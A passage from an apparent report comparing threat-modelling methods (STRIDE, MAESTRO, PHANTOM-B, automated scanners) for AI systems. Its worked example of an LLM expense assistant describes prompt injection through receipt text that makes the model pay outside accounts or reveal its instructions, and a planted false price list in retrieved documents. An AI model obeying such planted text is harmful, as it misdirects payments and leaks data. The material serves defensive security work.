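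The third year provides some evidence that STRIDE helps. Before using it, the four teams wrote security requirements for the system. They were asked to cover authentication, but all of them assumed that some form of it existed. After the STRIDE analysis, they required passwords that are hard to guess, sessions that expire and encrypted connections for login details. They also considered how customers could be sure they were dealing with the real system.

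This before-and-after comparison has no control group, so the improvement could have come from looking at the same system a second time. Scandariato and colleagues present it as a preliminary observation. They also note that some of the new requirements were too close to technical design. For example, some set rules about data stores when the concern was information.

The study as a whole is similarly limited because its participants were students, it used one system, and the teams recorded their own hours. Experienced professionals might find more threats. Two experts marked the earlier reports and disagreed on fewer than 4% of the threats, but only one expert marked the third-year reports. The researchers aimed to describe STRIDE's performance and did not compare it with another method.

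#### Later studies

Analysts sometimes miss threats because of the assumptions they make. Van Landuyt and Joosen (2021), in *A descriptive study of assumptions in STRIDE security threat modeling*, examined 640 written assumptions in 96 STRIDE models of the same system. Analysts used them mostly to exclude threats they considered less relevant. An analyst modelling the expense assistant might naturally assume that the provider's LLM is trustworthy, which would exclude the poisoned model from the analysis. STRIDE's categories would not be at fault, and an analyst using MAESTRO could make the same assumption.

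A count of threats can also mislead because it ignores their priority. *Finding Security Threats That Matter* (Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues, 2019) compared two threat analysis techniques in an industrial case study, one that considers risk at the start and one that leaves it until the end. Participants who considered risk first found twice as many high-priority threats and discussed in more detail whether each attack was feasible. The other participants found more medium and low-priority threats and finished early. Tuma and colleagues found no difference in how productively the two groups discovered high-priority threats, so finding the extra ones took more time. Comparing only the total number of threats could have favoured the second technique.

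Researchers have also compared variants of STRIDE in controlled experiments, and *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants* (2022) repeats one of them. These comparisons can help a team choose a variant, but they don't show whether any variant would do worse than MAESTRO or PHANTOM-B on an AI system.

### Scoring 16 frameworks against 193 threats

Researchers can read a framework's documents and count the threats it addresses, rather than watch people use it. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) does this for 16 AI security frameworks. The paper was written for Crew Scaler, an organisation with a pending application for non-profit status, in response to a NIST request for information.

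Nguyen and colleagues began with an 86-chapter technical description of multi-agent systems. They prompted a generative AI model to look for threats to each part, which produced about 1,700 candidates. A professional with an NVIDIA certification in agentic AI did the first review, removing or revising threats that were redundant, wrong or off topic. The final taxonomy has 193 main items in nine categories, such as memory poisoning, data leakage and trust exploitation. The researchers then scored each framework against every item on a three-point scale.

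OWASP's Agentic Security Initiative, which produced the list of 15 agent threats, came first with 65.3% and also led for the design phase. A toolkit for responsible generative AI from the US Defense Department's digital and AI office (CDAO) led for development and operation. Among the frameworks from outside OWASP, ATFAA with its companion SHIELD was the most specific about system architecture. The frameworks scored lowest on non-determinism (an agent can behave differently on different occasions), with an average of 1.231, followed by data leakage at 1.340. Five threats received no coverage from any framework.

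The 65.3% figure seems to be OWASP's share of the maximum points, not the share of threats it covers. Nguyen and colleagues state that no framework covers the majority of any single category, which would be impossible if OWASP covered 65.3% of the threats. If the scale runs from 1 to 3, as the category averages suggest, a framework that addressed none of the threats would still score 33%. OWASP's average would be about 1.96, just below the minimum of 2 that Nguyen and colleagues expected. If the scale were adjusted so that no coverage counted as zero, OWASP would score 48%.

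The paper's abstract and list of contributions give no score for STRIDE, ATLAS or MAESTRO, although the introduction mentions ATLAS as one of the frameworks practitioners use. The leading scores therefore show only that some AI documents come closer than others to this taxonomy, not whether an AI-specific framework finds threats that STRIDE misses.

#### A taxonomy that favours similar documents

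The way Nguyen and colleagues built the taxonomy affects the scores. Their prompts required the AI model to explain why each threat differed from risks already known for single AI models. This was meant to avoid repeating what NIST had already published, including its taxonomy of attacks and its AI Risk Management Framework. The method is sensible for finding new threats, but a framework about AI in general will score badly because the resulting list leaves out many of the threats it was written to address.

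The scoring favours lists of agent threats. OWASP's document and the taxonomy both list specific things that can go wrong with agents, so a scorer can match their entries. A risk management framework may instead contain instructions to identify threats, assign responsibility for them and keep records. A company that followed these instructions might find many of the 193 threats, but the framework would still score low because it names few of them itself.

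STRIDE would do even worse on this kind of test. In one of the taxonomy's detailed threats, an attacker corrupts the records that agents use to find each other on a network, and so redirects their messages. A competent analyst could find this threat by checking for spoofing, but a scorer looking for it in STRIDE's text would mark it as absent, because the six definitions don't mention agents or network addresses. As the students with threat trees showed, documents that mention more threats don't necessarily lead people to find more.

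Many of the detailed entries also describe ordinary infrastructure attacks, such as stealing service credentials or monopolising the graphics processors, that have larger effects when many agents share the same equipment. Two entries under the same heading describe attackers hiding in one of several identical copies of an agent, so the expert review evidently did not remove every repetition. Because the list was machine-generated and had only one named reviewer, its 193 items are better as a source of ideas than as a measure of everything that can go wrong.

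### An experiment that could settle the question

A decisive experiment would give teams of similar ability the same AI system, the same diagram and the same number of hours, and assign the methods at random. It would need at least three groups:

- STRIDE alone.
- STRIDE with a list of known AI attacks, about as long as MAESTRO's threat lists.
- MAESTRO.

The middle group matters most because MAESTRO combines knowledge of AI attacks with a procedure for finding connections between layers, and comparing it with STRIDE alone couldn't show which of the two made the difference. If the middle group did as well as the MAESTRO group, teams could keep STRIDE and add a list of AI attacks. If the MAESTRO group found more attacks that run through several parts of the system, the improvement would be due to its procedure. A fourth group could use STRIDE with PHANTOM-B.

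The answer key should not come from any of the methods. The researchers could plant known flaws in a working system and attack it to confirm that each one is real. They would then add every valid threat that any team found, so that teams could get credit for threats the researchers had not expected. For the expense assistant, the planted flaws might include a false price list among the policy documents, a payment tool that accepts unregistered accounts, and a log that omits the text that led to each payment. The system should also have some flaws that can cause harm without an attacker, such as an LLM that invents rules, and some ordinary ones, such as a weak password policy. Otherwise, the experiment couldn't show whether a team that concentrates on AI neglects everything else.

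Experts would mark the reports without knowing which method each team had used. Someone would first have to rewrite the threats in plain language, because a phrase like "a layer 2 threat" would reveal the method. The experts should record the total number of threats, which ones are incorrect, and how serious the correct ones are. Scandariato and colleagues mention an earlier experiment with 63 students in which attack trees seemed to produce more threats than a method called misuse cases, but its researchers had not checked whether the threats were correct.

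Such an experiment would have to be large. In the first two years of the student study, the share of threats that teams found had a standard deviation of 25 percentage points. With that much variation, researchers would need about 44 teams in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 15 points between two methods at the usual 5% significance level. About 16 teams per group would be enough to detect a difference of 25 points, but the student study had 14 teams altogether.

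Researchers could reduce these numbers by having each team analyse two systems, using a different method for each, so that each team is compared with itself. Half the teams would have to use the methods in the opposite order, because people improve with practice. Even so, teams that used MAESTRO first would remember its AI threats when they used STRIDE, which would make STRIDE look better than it is.

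In a cheaper experiment, researchers could run STRIDE-GPT and the MAESTRO Analyzer many times on the same descriptions of AP2, using the same LLM for both. People would then check both the proposed matches and the threats left unmatched. This would show how much of the 16-threat gap remains when software does both analyses, but not how well people use either method.

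## How hard are these methods to learn and use?

A method that finds more threats helps only if a team has the time to learn and use it, has the expertise it requires, and can act on enough of what it finds. Researchers have measured some of these factors for STRIDE. For example, Scandariato and colleagues' student teams put roughly 25 hours of combined work into analysing a small system. Most of the figures for AI-specific frameworks are estimates by the people who publish the frameworks.

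### Shostack's ratings

In the PHANTOM-B white paper, Shostack rates his own method alongside six others.

| Method | Effort to learn | Effort to use | Threat uniqueness | Detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHANTOM-B | Low | Low | High | Low |
| MITRE ATLAS | High | High | Medium | High |
| Berryville's risk analysis for LLMs | High | High | High | High |
| OWASP AI Exchange | Medium | Medium | High | Medium |
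| OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications | Low | Medium | Low | High |
| Google SAIF | Medium | Low | High | High |
| MAESTRO | Very high | High | Not evaluated | Not evaluated |

He gives no measurements to support the ratings, such as hours of training or the length of a typical analysis. He gives MAESTRO the worst rating for learning, although he evaluated neither its threats nor its detail. His stated reason is that it does not follow his own four questions. This reason is weak because a team that uses those questions would already know most of MAESTRO's steps. MAESTRO's layers are a more likely obstacle, since even the Texas Tech researchers applied them inconsistently.

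Shostack also does not define "threat uniqueness". He marks ATLAS down for overlapping with ATT&CK, and the OWASP Top 10 for overlapping with STRIDE. By that standard, PHANTOM-B's "high" rating looks generous, because three of its eight letters mostly lead to threats that STRIDE also covers.

PHANTOM-B is short, which makes the "low" ratings for effort easier to believe. But a short question can be easy to learn and still hard to answer. Someone who has never seen a prompt injection will understand the question "How could someone prompt inject?" but may not know how to answer it.

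### MAESTRO in half an hour or ten phases

MAESTRO's *Quickstart*, part of the Agentic Threat Modeling playbook, sets out a 30-minute analysis. The team spends five minutes on the business context, five on sorting components into layers, five on trust boundaries, ten on threats and five on defences. It should identify 10 to 15 threats, along with one way to prevent and one way to detect each serious threat.

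Ten minutes for the threats leaves about 22 seconds to decide whether each of the checklist's 27 entries applies. Within the ten minutes, the team also has to record who might carry out each attack that applies, how, and what its effect and severity would be. A team that already knows the expense assistant well might manage this, but it would be much harder for people who first have to work out that a false price list is a case of "RAG poisoning", the checklist's term for planting material in the documents that an LLM retrieves.

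If four people did finish in half an hour, they would have spent two person-hours in total and recorded five to seven threats per person-hour. The students using STRIDE found 1.8 correct threats per hour. This comparison unfairly favours the quick version, because the students had to describe concrete threats that experts then marked, while the *Quickstart* team picks entries from a list and nobody marks the result. The playbook includes a warning that the result "is not a complete threat model". Unlike Huang's original lists, the checklist includes prompt injection and hallucination.

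The full MAESTRO process has ten phases and no estimate of how long they take, but the records it requires give some idea. For each threat, the team considers four kinds of control, which prevent an attack, detect it, help the company recover or deter the attacker. With 15 threats, that makes 60 decisions before anyone checks the code. Every risk the company accepts or postpones needs a named owner, and critical ones need a monthly review.

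The playbook is inconsistent about how often to review the whole threat model. One passage requires a review at least every quarter, while another requires quarterly reviews only for high-risk systems. Most companies create between 10 and 100 models a year, according to Threat Modeling Connect's *How many threat models does your team create in a year?*, a discussion post from a practitioners' community. Under the stricter rule, a company with 50 models would have to do 200 reviews a year.

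To decide which defences to build first, the team uses a formula:

priority = (severity × likelihood × implementation gap) ÷ cost

The implementation gap is how much of the defence is still missing. Suppose low, medium and high count as 1, 2 and 3. For the expense assistant, a rule that blocks unregistered payees might score 3 × 2 × 3 ÷ 1 = 18, and manual approval of every payment 3 × 2 × 3 ÷ 3 = 6. The formula sensibly favours cheap defences against serious threats, but the ranking's reliability depends on the accuracy of the estimates. If the team lowers its likelihood estimate by one step, the first score drops to 9.

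In the eighth phase, the team checks that the defences exist in the code. If a company buys software and cannot inspect the source code, it must treat a defence as merely planned unless the supplier provides evidence, such as an independent audit. The company with the expense assistant would therefore not count the provider's prompt-injection filter as protection if its only evidence were a sales page.

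### How organisations do threat modelling

One advantage of STRIDE is that many people already know it. Shostack + Friends Blog's *State of Threat Modeling 2024-2025* summarises a Threat Modeling Connect survey, with input from more than 60 organisations, in which 88% of respondents said their company's approach included STRIDE. People who answer a threat-modelling community's survey are probably keener on the practice than most, so the figure is weak evidence about companies in general.

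*Threat modeling state of practice in Dutch organizations* (Verreydt, Yskout and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with 13 people in security roles at seven large organisations. The interviews took place between August 2022 and February 2023, before AI agents were common. STRIDE was the method participants mentioned most. One participant's organisation had chosen it because it was "very easy to explain and very accessible".

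Participants still doubted that development teams could use it alone. Some teams didn't read the training material, and those that did usually still needed a security specialist in the room. One participant thought that developers who had seen it done once could do all but the last 5%, which would need a security specialist. With AI systems, that last part may be larger, because the specialist may not know the attacks either.

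Preparation also took time. Teams often began a session by correcting the diagram, since the documentation was rarely up to date. One participant found that the work grew quickly with the number of data flows and that STRIDE was cumbersome in short development cycles. MAESTRO and PHANTOM-B would still require this preparation, since both depend on an accurate picture of the system.

#### What makes the practice last

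The Dutch participants put more weight on motivation than on the choice of method. Most wanted developers to see the value of threat modelling for themselves, and feared that making it compulsory would turn it into box-ticking. Several thought the method mattered little as long as the team started thinking about security. They were giving opinions rather than comparing results, and as security staff they had reason to favour whatever got developers involved. But if they are right, a team may get more from a wallet card it enjoys using than from a thorough playbook it abandons after one project.

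Fixing the threats was harder than listing them. Follow-up was mostly informal and depended on the product owner, the person who decides what the developers work on next. Security teams also had a backlog of high-risk applications that were already live and whose designs were difficult or impossible to change. Starting earlier could help, and in one case threat modelling during procurement later prevented a ransomware attack.

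The company behind the expense assistant can make its payment tool refuse unregistered accounts with a small change to its own code, but it can't retrain the provider's LLM. The Dutch participants said it was slow to get an outside host to fix even an ordinary problem. So if a method produces many findings about the model itself, a company that rents its model won't be able to act on many of them.

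Open-source projects have even less time for this work. Kaur, Powers and colleagues (2025) interviewed 25 open-source developers for *Threat modeling is very formal, it's very technical* and found that almost all considered threats informally, as they came to mind. Most saw established methods such as STRIDE and attack trees as heavy. Many were volunteers without security training and doubted that a structured method would work without an expert. Because the researchers mainly approached security-related projects, structured methods are probably even rarer in other projects. The researchers did not test whether the informal approach missed more threats.

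As a compromise, the security team of one large project in the study wrote a checklist based on a structured analysis with outside auditors. All developers used the checklist when reviewing code and did not need to know the threat model. When someone reported a vulnerability, the team considered whether to update the list. A checklist for the expense assistant might include "Does this change let the LLM choose who gets paid?" That question is more specific than any PHANTOM-B prompt, but somebody has to do the full analysis first to know that it matters.

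#### How experts work

Experts do not necessarily follow a method's steps either. In *There are rabbit holes I want to go down*, Thompson, McLaughlin and colleagues asked 12 medical-device security experts to think of threats and defences for two devices. The experts kept switching strategies instead of working through a list in order. The last five phases of the MAESTRO playbook, by contrast, must be done in strict order. A fixed order might still help beginners, who have fewer strategies to switch between.

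One of the experts' strategies was to follow a use case, meaning something a person does with the device. This would suit the expense assistant. An analyst who follows one genuine claim from upload to payment has to consider where the policy passages come from, and so reaches the false price list without using layers. Thompson and colleagues also found that the experts had to consider patient safety, but that it was unclear how best to combine it with security.

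### Teaching people to look for connections

One of the main reasons to use MAESTRO is to find attacks that run through several components. In *Introducing Systems Thinking as a Framework for Teaching and Assessing Threat Modeling*, Joshi, Mukherjee and colleagues (2024) studied whether students in a software engineering course at Purdue University could learn to look for such threats while still using STRIDE. In autumn 2023, the instructor added a lecture on systems thinking, which focuses on how parts affect one another. The researchers then scored five team projects from each of three terms on a scale from 0 to 3.

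| Average score | Autumn 2021 | Spring 2023 | Autumn 2023, with the lecture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modelling the system | 2.85 | 2.60 | 3.00 |
| Analysing threats with STRIDE | 2.49 | 2.40 | 2.74 |
| Recognising relationships between components | 1.40 | 1.40 | 2.80 |
| Considering different perspectives | 2.40 | 1.60 | 2.40 |

The first two groups could apply STRIDE well but paid little attention to how components affected one another. After one extra lecture, the third group scored twice as high for relationships.

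Changes other than the lecture may explain part of the improvement. The instructor also revised the assignment to ask directly for a risk that arises when components interact, so teams could have scored better simply by answering that question. They also used a new modelling tool, and 15 projects is a small sample. The scores reflect what the students wrote, not how many real attacks they found. If the question alone caused most of the improvement, a team could get some of the benefit of MAESTRO's cross-layer step by adding one line to its STRIDE template.

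### Machine-learning staff and security staff

Work on an AI system also involves people with different training. In the MAESTRO playbook, security engineers start with the overview and the ten-phase process, while AI engineers start with the layers, risk factors and checklists. Each group has less to read, but one may come to the first meeting with a procedure and the other with a list of threats. The playbook includes no way to check whether the two groups then understand each other.

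In the Dutch interviews, Verreydt and colleagues found that teams in the same organisation could interpret one threat model differently, and a participant warned that people from different departments had to be careful with language. The interviews did not cover machine-learning staff, so they are only indirect evidence that AI and security engineers might misunderstand each other. With the expense assistant, for example, an AI engineer might report that the LLM accepts 2% of forged receipts and regard that as a good result, while a security engineer would expect an attacker to keep trying. Writing the finding as "a dishonest employee can resubmit forgeries until one passes" gives both engineers the same problem to solve.

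### Automated tools

Software can save a team much of the writing. AWS's *Quickstart* describes AWS Security Agent, which reads design documents, source code or both. The tool produces an overview of the system and a list of threats, each with a severity rating, a STRIDE category and recommendations. The overview is worth checking first, because any mistake in it will carry over into the list of threats. LLM-based tools sometimes list components that the system does not have.

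The MAESTRO playbook also works as an agent inside Anthropic's Claude Code. The user describes the system, its boundaries and its valuable data. The agent then drafts the threats, defences, remaining risks and final report for the user to confirm. This could make the ten phases much less work, but the user still has to supply the facts that the Dutch teams found hard to obtain. Everything the user enters, which could include source code and details of unfixed weaknesses, goes to Anthropic. The project also warns against unofficial copies, since someone could have altered the agent's instructions or weakened its recommended defences.

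Checking a draft takes expertise. STRIDE-GPT missed a third of the threats in the payment-protocol study, and a reviewer who sees only the draft may not notice what is missing. In the PHANTOM-B white paper, Shostack recalls a student who called an LLM's diagram "pretty good" although it had no trust boundaries, which the class had just discussed. This is only one anecdote, but it shows the kind of over-reliance covered by the O in PHANTOM-B.

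Participants in the Dutch study had different complaints about older tools. They said Microsoft's tool needed too much detailed input, and that teams without security knowledge might disregard its output. One participant described a scenario in which such a tool opened a ticket for every threat and developers found ten thousand of them. None of the organisations ran threat modelling in its build pipeline, the automated checks that code goes through before release.

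#### A scanner in the build pipeline

TITO, the code scanner described by the Cloud Security Alliance, does run there. Steven Leath and Ken Huang tried it on a sample agent that could run commands, handle files, browse the web, query a database and send notifications. The scan took about three seconds and identified 24 assets, 169 data flows and nine threats. It labelled the threats by STRIDE category and MAESTRO layer, and produced 204 recommendations.

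The speed is impressive, and one finding was clearly useful. The scanner traced a user's message through the LLM to tools that could run commands, with no permission check. A similar scan of the expense assistant might detect if a developer removed the check on payees. But 204 recommendations for nine threats is about 23 per threat, and somebody has to decide which ones matter. TITO ranks them, and protecting stored data and credentials dealt with nearly half of the threats.

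TITO can also compare a proposed change with the existing code and report only the threats that the change introduces. Developers need this because, according to Leath and Huang, every agent with access to tools has critical findings. Without the comparison, a scanner set to block all code with critical findings would block every change to such an agent until someone fixed those findings.

Comparing changes can miss problems that are serious only in combination. In the sample agent, four medium-severity findings looked minor individually but together showed that nothing checked the data between the user and the database. A company that blocks only high-severity changes might approve four such changes one at a time.

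The scanner concentrates on MAESTRO's first three layers because it reads code. It would not detect the false price list, which finance staff add to the policy documents after the software is running. Comparing code would also not reveal that the provider had replaced the LLM with a new version. In their account of the scan, Leath and Huang do not say how many of the nine threats a person confirmed or how many others the scanner missed. They say that developers who use TITO start adding checks earlier, and call the change measurable, but they give no measurement.

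### Which claims have figures behind them?

Of the main usability claims that the publishers of PHANTOM-B, MAESTRO and TITO make, only TITO's speed comes with a measurement.

| Claim | Evidence given |
|---|---|
| A team can apply PHANTOM-B to an LLM deployment in under an hour | No recorded times |
| PHANTOM-B takes little effort to learn | Its creator's rating |
| MAESTRO takes very high effort to learn | A rating by the creator of PHANTOM-B |
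| A team can make a basic MAESTRO model in 30 minutes | A timetable, but no trial |
| TITO scans an agent's code in about three seconds | The developers' timing of one sample system |
| TITO changes how developers work | Teams' reports, without figures |

Researchers could test the other claims by modelling their work on an earlier field study. According to Kaur and colleagues, Stevens and colleagues trained staff at New York City Cyber Command in Center of Gravity analysis, then observed their threat modelling over time. Researchers could do the same with PHANTOM-B and MAESTRO at companies that are building AI agents. They would record the hours spent on training and analysis, how often the team needed outside help, and how many findings led to a fix. They could return six months later to see whether anyone was still using the method.

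## Should a team use an AI-specific method alongside its classical one?

Nobody has compared the methods fairly, so advice on whether to use one or both rests on argument and experience. Much of it comes from people who sell training, tools or consulting. One example is Novack's *Threat Modeling AI Systems*, a post announcing a new course from his firm, Shostack + Associates. He describes two camps among the security practitioners the firm talks to. One camp thinks AI security is ordinary security applied to a new kind of application, and the other thinks AI needs entirely new frameworks. Novack places the truth "somewhere in the middle".

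### The case for each position

Much of the support for treating AI as an ordinary application comes from Microsoft's guidance on machine learning. *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies* (Marshall, Parikh and colleagues, 2019) compares attacks on AI with older kinds of attack.

| Attack on AI | Older parallel |
|---|---|
| Inputs crafted to get a particular wrong answer | Remote elevation of privilege |
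| Noise that makes a model misclassify at random | Temporary denial of service |
| Poisoning aimed at particular decisions | A compromised machine that gives the attacker a lasting place on the network |
| Poisoning that ruins a whole data set | Denial of service against a valuable asset |
| Reconstructing private training data | Covert information disclosure |

They also warn that neglecting ordinary security makes attacks on AI easier. *Threat modeling a machine learning system*, a post on the security blog Embrace The Red, went further and used STRIDE unchanged. An automated tool produced 96 threats, many of them repetitive. This shows that a team can apply STRIDE to machine learning, but not that the list included the most serious threats. Shostack + Associates adds that teams working through AI catalogues often rediscover threats that STRIDE already covers.

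Microsoft (2026) takes the opposite view in a post, stating that traditional threat models "fail to account for AI-specific attack vectors" such as prompt injection and data poisoning. Its example is a login system that uses an AI model to recognise people. An attacker poisons the training data so that the model accepts a picture of a raccoon with a monocle, and anyone with the picture can then log in. An engineer could check this system's passwords, permissions and network connections without finding anything wrong.

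That is a good argument for teaching engineers how models learn, but a weaker one for replacing STRIDE, which covers the poisoned data as tampering and the false login as spoofing. Microsoft doesn't propose replacing it either, since the post describes AI guidance that the company is adding to its existing development process. Resilient Cyber's *Orchestrating Agentic AI Securely* also argues that gaps in older frameworks create a need for a new one, MAESTRO. It was written by a self-described friend of Huang who has contributed to some of Huang's books.

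Most practitioners who have published worked examples recommend combining methods. Bishop Fox uses STRIDE for a broad view of the system and MAESTRO for a closer look at the AI. Schneider says his attack scenarios add to traditional threat modelling and do not replace it. Esperón (2025), in *MAESTRO*, says the same of the MAESTRO framework, although Huang introduced it as one that "moves beyond traditional methods".

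All of them have a commercial interest. Bishop Fox and Schneider review systems for clients, Huang runs a training and consulting firm, and Esperón works for IriusRisk, whose threat-modelling software now includes MAESTRO. A customer who believes AI security is ordinary security has little reason to buy an AI course or an AI feature. The sellers' agreement is therefore weak evidence that a team needs both kinds of method.

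A better reason to use both is that web developers have long combined a general method with a list of attacks on their own technology. Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling* recommends STRIDE, but because engineers are unlikely to think of every technical threat on their own, it also recommends studying lists of known weaknesses, such as OWASP's Top Ten for web applications. A team that adds PHANTOM-B or an AI catalogue to STRIDE is doing the same thing, and it hardly matters whether the team calls this ordinary security or a new method.

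### What official guidance asks for

Microsoft's newer guidance also combines old and new. In Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems*, the company gives teams three things to do first:

- Map where untrusted data enters the system.
- Decide what the system must never do.
- Plan how to detect and respond to failures at scale.

None of these requires a new framework. The expense assistant's untrusted data includes receipts and outside documents such as a conference price list, and one thing the assistant must never do is pay an account that doesn't belong to the employee.

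The guidance exaggerates some differences between old and new practice. According to it, teams doing traditional threat modelling assume they can remove risks completely, whereas teams doing AI threat modelling aim to limit the damage. But Microsoft already says in its general guidance that security isn't "all or nothing" and recommends partial defences. Teams using the four questions have also always been able to accept a risk.

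Microsoft gives more useful advice on priorities, which is to use impact to decide which threats come first and likelihood to choose the response. Multiplying impact by likelihood can make a severe threat look unimportant, yet a failure that occurs once in a million interactions could happen thousands of times a day in a product used worldwide. Scale matters less for the expense assistant. At 2,000 claims a month, an accidental one-in-a-million failure would happen about once every 40 years. But attacks aren't accidental, so the payment tool still deserves attention first.

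NIST is adapting its existing security controls to AI. *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* proposes separate sets of controls, called "overlays", tailored to generative AI, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents and AI developers. NIST released the paper in August 2025 and was still asking for comments on an outline for predictive AI in early 2026. The overlays will help teams choose defences, but teams will still have to find the threats themselves. NIST has also drafted a Cyber AI Profile, which turns established risk management practices into advice on AI (Pivot Point Security, 2026).

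#### Do any rules require an AI-specific method?

Some rules require a threat model or something close to it. Kohnfelder and Shostack (2025), in *Publish Your Threat Models!*, discuss three:

- The EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires makers of many digital products to include a cybersecurity risk assessment in their technical documentation, with effect from late 2027.
- Makers of medical devices give threat models to US regulators when they apply for approval.
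- Australian guidance tells buyers of industrial control technology to ask for a "full and detailed threat model".

As Kohnfelder and Shostack describe them, none of the three prescribes a method for AI. They argue that threat models should be public, and they read the EU law as nearly requiring this. They also cite 2023 guidelines on secure AI development in which the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and its US counterpart favour "radical transparency and accountability". That principle is about what a company should disclose and doesn't determine how its team should look for threats.

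The EU law could still make AI threats hard to leave out. It requires makers to tell users about known or foreseeable circumstances that may lead to significant cybersecurity risks. A company that sold the expense assistant to others could hardly claim that prompt injection was unforeseeable. It would need to identify that threat, whether it used STRIDE, PHANTOM-B or a catalogue.

AIUC-1, a voluntary standard for AI agents from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, comes closest to an AI-specific requirement. Schneider explains that an outside auditor certifies an agent for one year and retests it every quarter. Most of the standard's about 50 requirements concern what a company must be able to show, such as which services its agent can reach.

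In May 2026, OWASP published a table that links its Top 10 for Agentic Applications to these requirements. The company with the expense assistant could start from "tool misuse", find the requirement to restrict unsafe tool calls, and show the auditor the payment tool's limits. OWASP warns that a linked requirement is relevant to the risk but may not be sufficient to address it. The table also lists eight gaps in the standard. Schneider recommends recording why each extra defence exists, so that nobody later removes it because the standard doesn't require it.

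### A combined analysis of the expense assistant

Suppose the company with the expense assistant uses both kinds of method. Its team draws one data flow diagram and then takes four steps:

1. It applies STRIDE to the whole diagram.
2. It asks the PHANTOM-B questions about the LLM.
3. It follows an attack across several components, using the false price list as its scenario.
4. It uses catalogues to find known attacks that it can test. Here they are OWASP's Top 10 for LLM Applications and the ATLAS case study of Microsoft's attack on its own model.

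Using the same diagram for both methods saves time. In its general guidance, Microsoft recommends reserving at least two hours for a session and expects the team to spend the first hour understanding the system. The team doesn't need to repeat that hour for PHANTOM-B.

The table below merges the findings. A catalogue entry counts as a repeat if its heading covers the finding, so "misinformation" covers an invented expense rule.

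| No. | Finding | First found by | Found again by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Someone with a stolen password files claims as a colleague | STRIDE | |
| 2 | A poisoned LLM approves any receipt from a certain hotel | STRIDE | PHANTOM-B, catalogue |
| 3 | The log lacks the text that led to a payment | STRIDE | Scenario |
| 4 | Text on a receipt makes the LLM reveal its standing instructions | STRIDE | PHANTOM-B, catalogue |
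| 5 | Thousands of uploads use up the company's quota | STRIDE | Catalogue |
| 6 | Text on a receipt makes the LLM pay an outside account | STRIDE | PHANTOM-B, catalogue |
| 7 | A persuasive story gets a forbidden expense approved | PHANTOM-B | Catalogue |
| 8 | The LLM rejects a valid claim by citing an invented rule | PHANTOM-B | Catalogue |
| 9 | The LLM applies an allowance it learned from other companies' policies | PHANTOM-B | Catalogue |
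| 10 | The LLM questions receipts in some languages more often | PHANTOM-B | |
| 11 | Nobody can give an employee the real reason for a refusal | PHANTOM-B | |
| 12 | A payment rule exists only as a sentence in the LLM's instructions | PHANTOM-B | |
| 13 | Nobody checks a payment before the bank carries it out | PHANTOM-B | Scenario, catalogue |
| 14 | A false price list sends a refund to an attacker weeks later | Scenario | Catalogue |
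| 15 | The company has deleted the record of who added the price list | Scenario | |
| 16 | An employee practises with forged receipts on the same LLM elsewhere | Catalogue | |
| 17 | Long uploads run up a large bill without causing an outage | Catalogue | |

STRIDE produced six findings. PHANTOM-B added seven and repeated three, the scenario added two and repeated two, and the catalogues added two and repeated nine.

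These numbers illustrate the procedure and are not evidence about the methods, because they depend on the order of the steps and on what the analyst knows. If the team had begun with the catalogues, it would have found 11 of the 17 threats there. STRIDE would then have added only two, PHANTOM-B three and the scenario one. Findings 4 and 6 count for STRIDE only because the analyst had already heard of prompt injection.

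The list also omits two threats suggested by a similar expense agent in the MAESTRO playbook. An employee can resubmit a doubtful claim until it passes, or word a claim so that the software retrieves a more generous rule.

#### From findings to tests and repairs

The nine repeats from the catalogues are still useful because this step is for choosing tests. The team can upload receipts with hidden instructions to a copy of the system (findings 4 and 6), add a false price list and submit honest claims (14), and measure the cost of the longest allowed uploads (5 and 17). It has to devise some tests without a catalogue, such as the one for language bias (10).

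The 17 findings need fewer than 17 repairs because some repairs address more than one finding. Restricting the payment tool to the employee's registered account stops the payments to outside accounts in findings 6 and 14. A ceiling on each payment limits the losses from findings 7 and 16. Keeping the exact text behind each payment and a history of changes to the company's policy documents addresses findings 3 and 15.

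The team should therefore merge duplicates in the list before it asks developers to do anything. Otherwise, the developers might receive the same rule about payees three times, once for elevation of privilege (from STRIDE), once for prompt injection (from PHANTOM-B) and once for a false price list (from the scenario).

### Choosing the extra steps

A team with less time can skip some of these steps. The choices below are based on what each method covers, not on studies that tested them, and they assume that the team has already applied STRIDE to the whole system.

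| System | Worth adding | Can usually skip | Reopen the analysis when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot on a hosted model | PHANTOM-B | MAESTRO and most of ATLAS | The chatbot gains a tool, a memory or documents to search, or the provider changes the model |
| Agent with tools | PHANTOM-B and a scenario for each dangerous tool | MAESTRO's full threat lists | The agent gains a tool, a permission or a source of data, or people stop approving its actions |
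| Several interacting agents | MAESTRO's search for attacks that cross between parts | PHANTOM-B on every copy of the same agent | Someone adds an agent or a shared data store, or agents begin communicating in a new way |
| Organisation that trains its own model | An analysis of the training data and the relevant parts of ATLAS | PHANTOM-B, unless the organisation also uses the model in a product | The organisation adds a data source, retrains the model or gives new people access to it |

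Kohnfelder and Shostack say a team should revisit any threat model after events such as a security incident, an attack on somebody else's product that might also work on the team's own, or a change in the surrounding technology. They also suggest periodic reviews, for instance once a year. A company that rents an LLM has a particular reason to do these reviews, because the provider can change the model while the company's diagram stays the same.

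#### A chatbot on a hosted model

A chatbot without tools can do harm mainly through what it tells people or reveals. PHANTOM-B covers much of this in nine questions, and its wider question about where data can end up matters even for a simple chatbot. Microsoft's *Complete AI threat modeling* recommends that applications with sensitive data treat all outside input as untrusted and keep it separate from the system's instructions. The LLM may still confuse the two, as in the expense assistant example, so separation reduces the risk but doesn't remove it.

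The team can skip the multi-step scenario as long as the chatbot can't pass an attack on to anything else, but would need it if developers let the chatbot search documents or remember conversations.

New users can also change the risk, even if the software stays the same. Microsoft points out that models work less well in some languages and dialects, so a launch in another country is a reason to review the threat model again. Kohnfelder and Shostack give a similar warning about products designed for experts and later offered to everyone.

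#### An agent with tools

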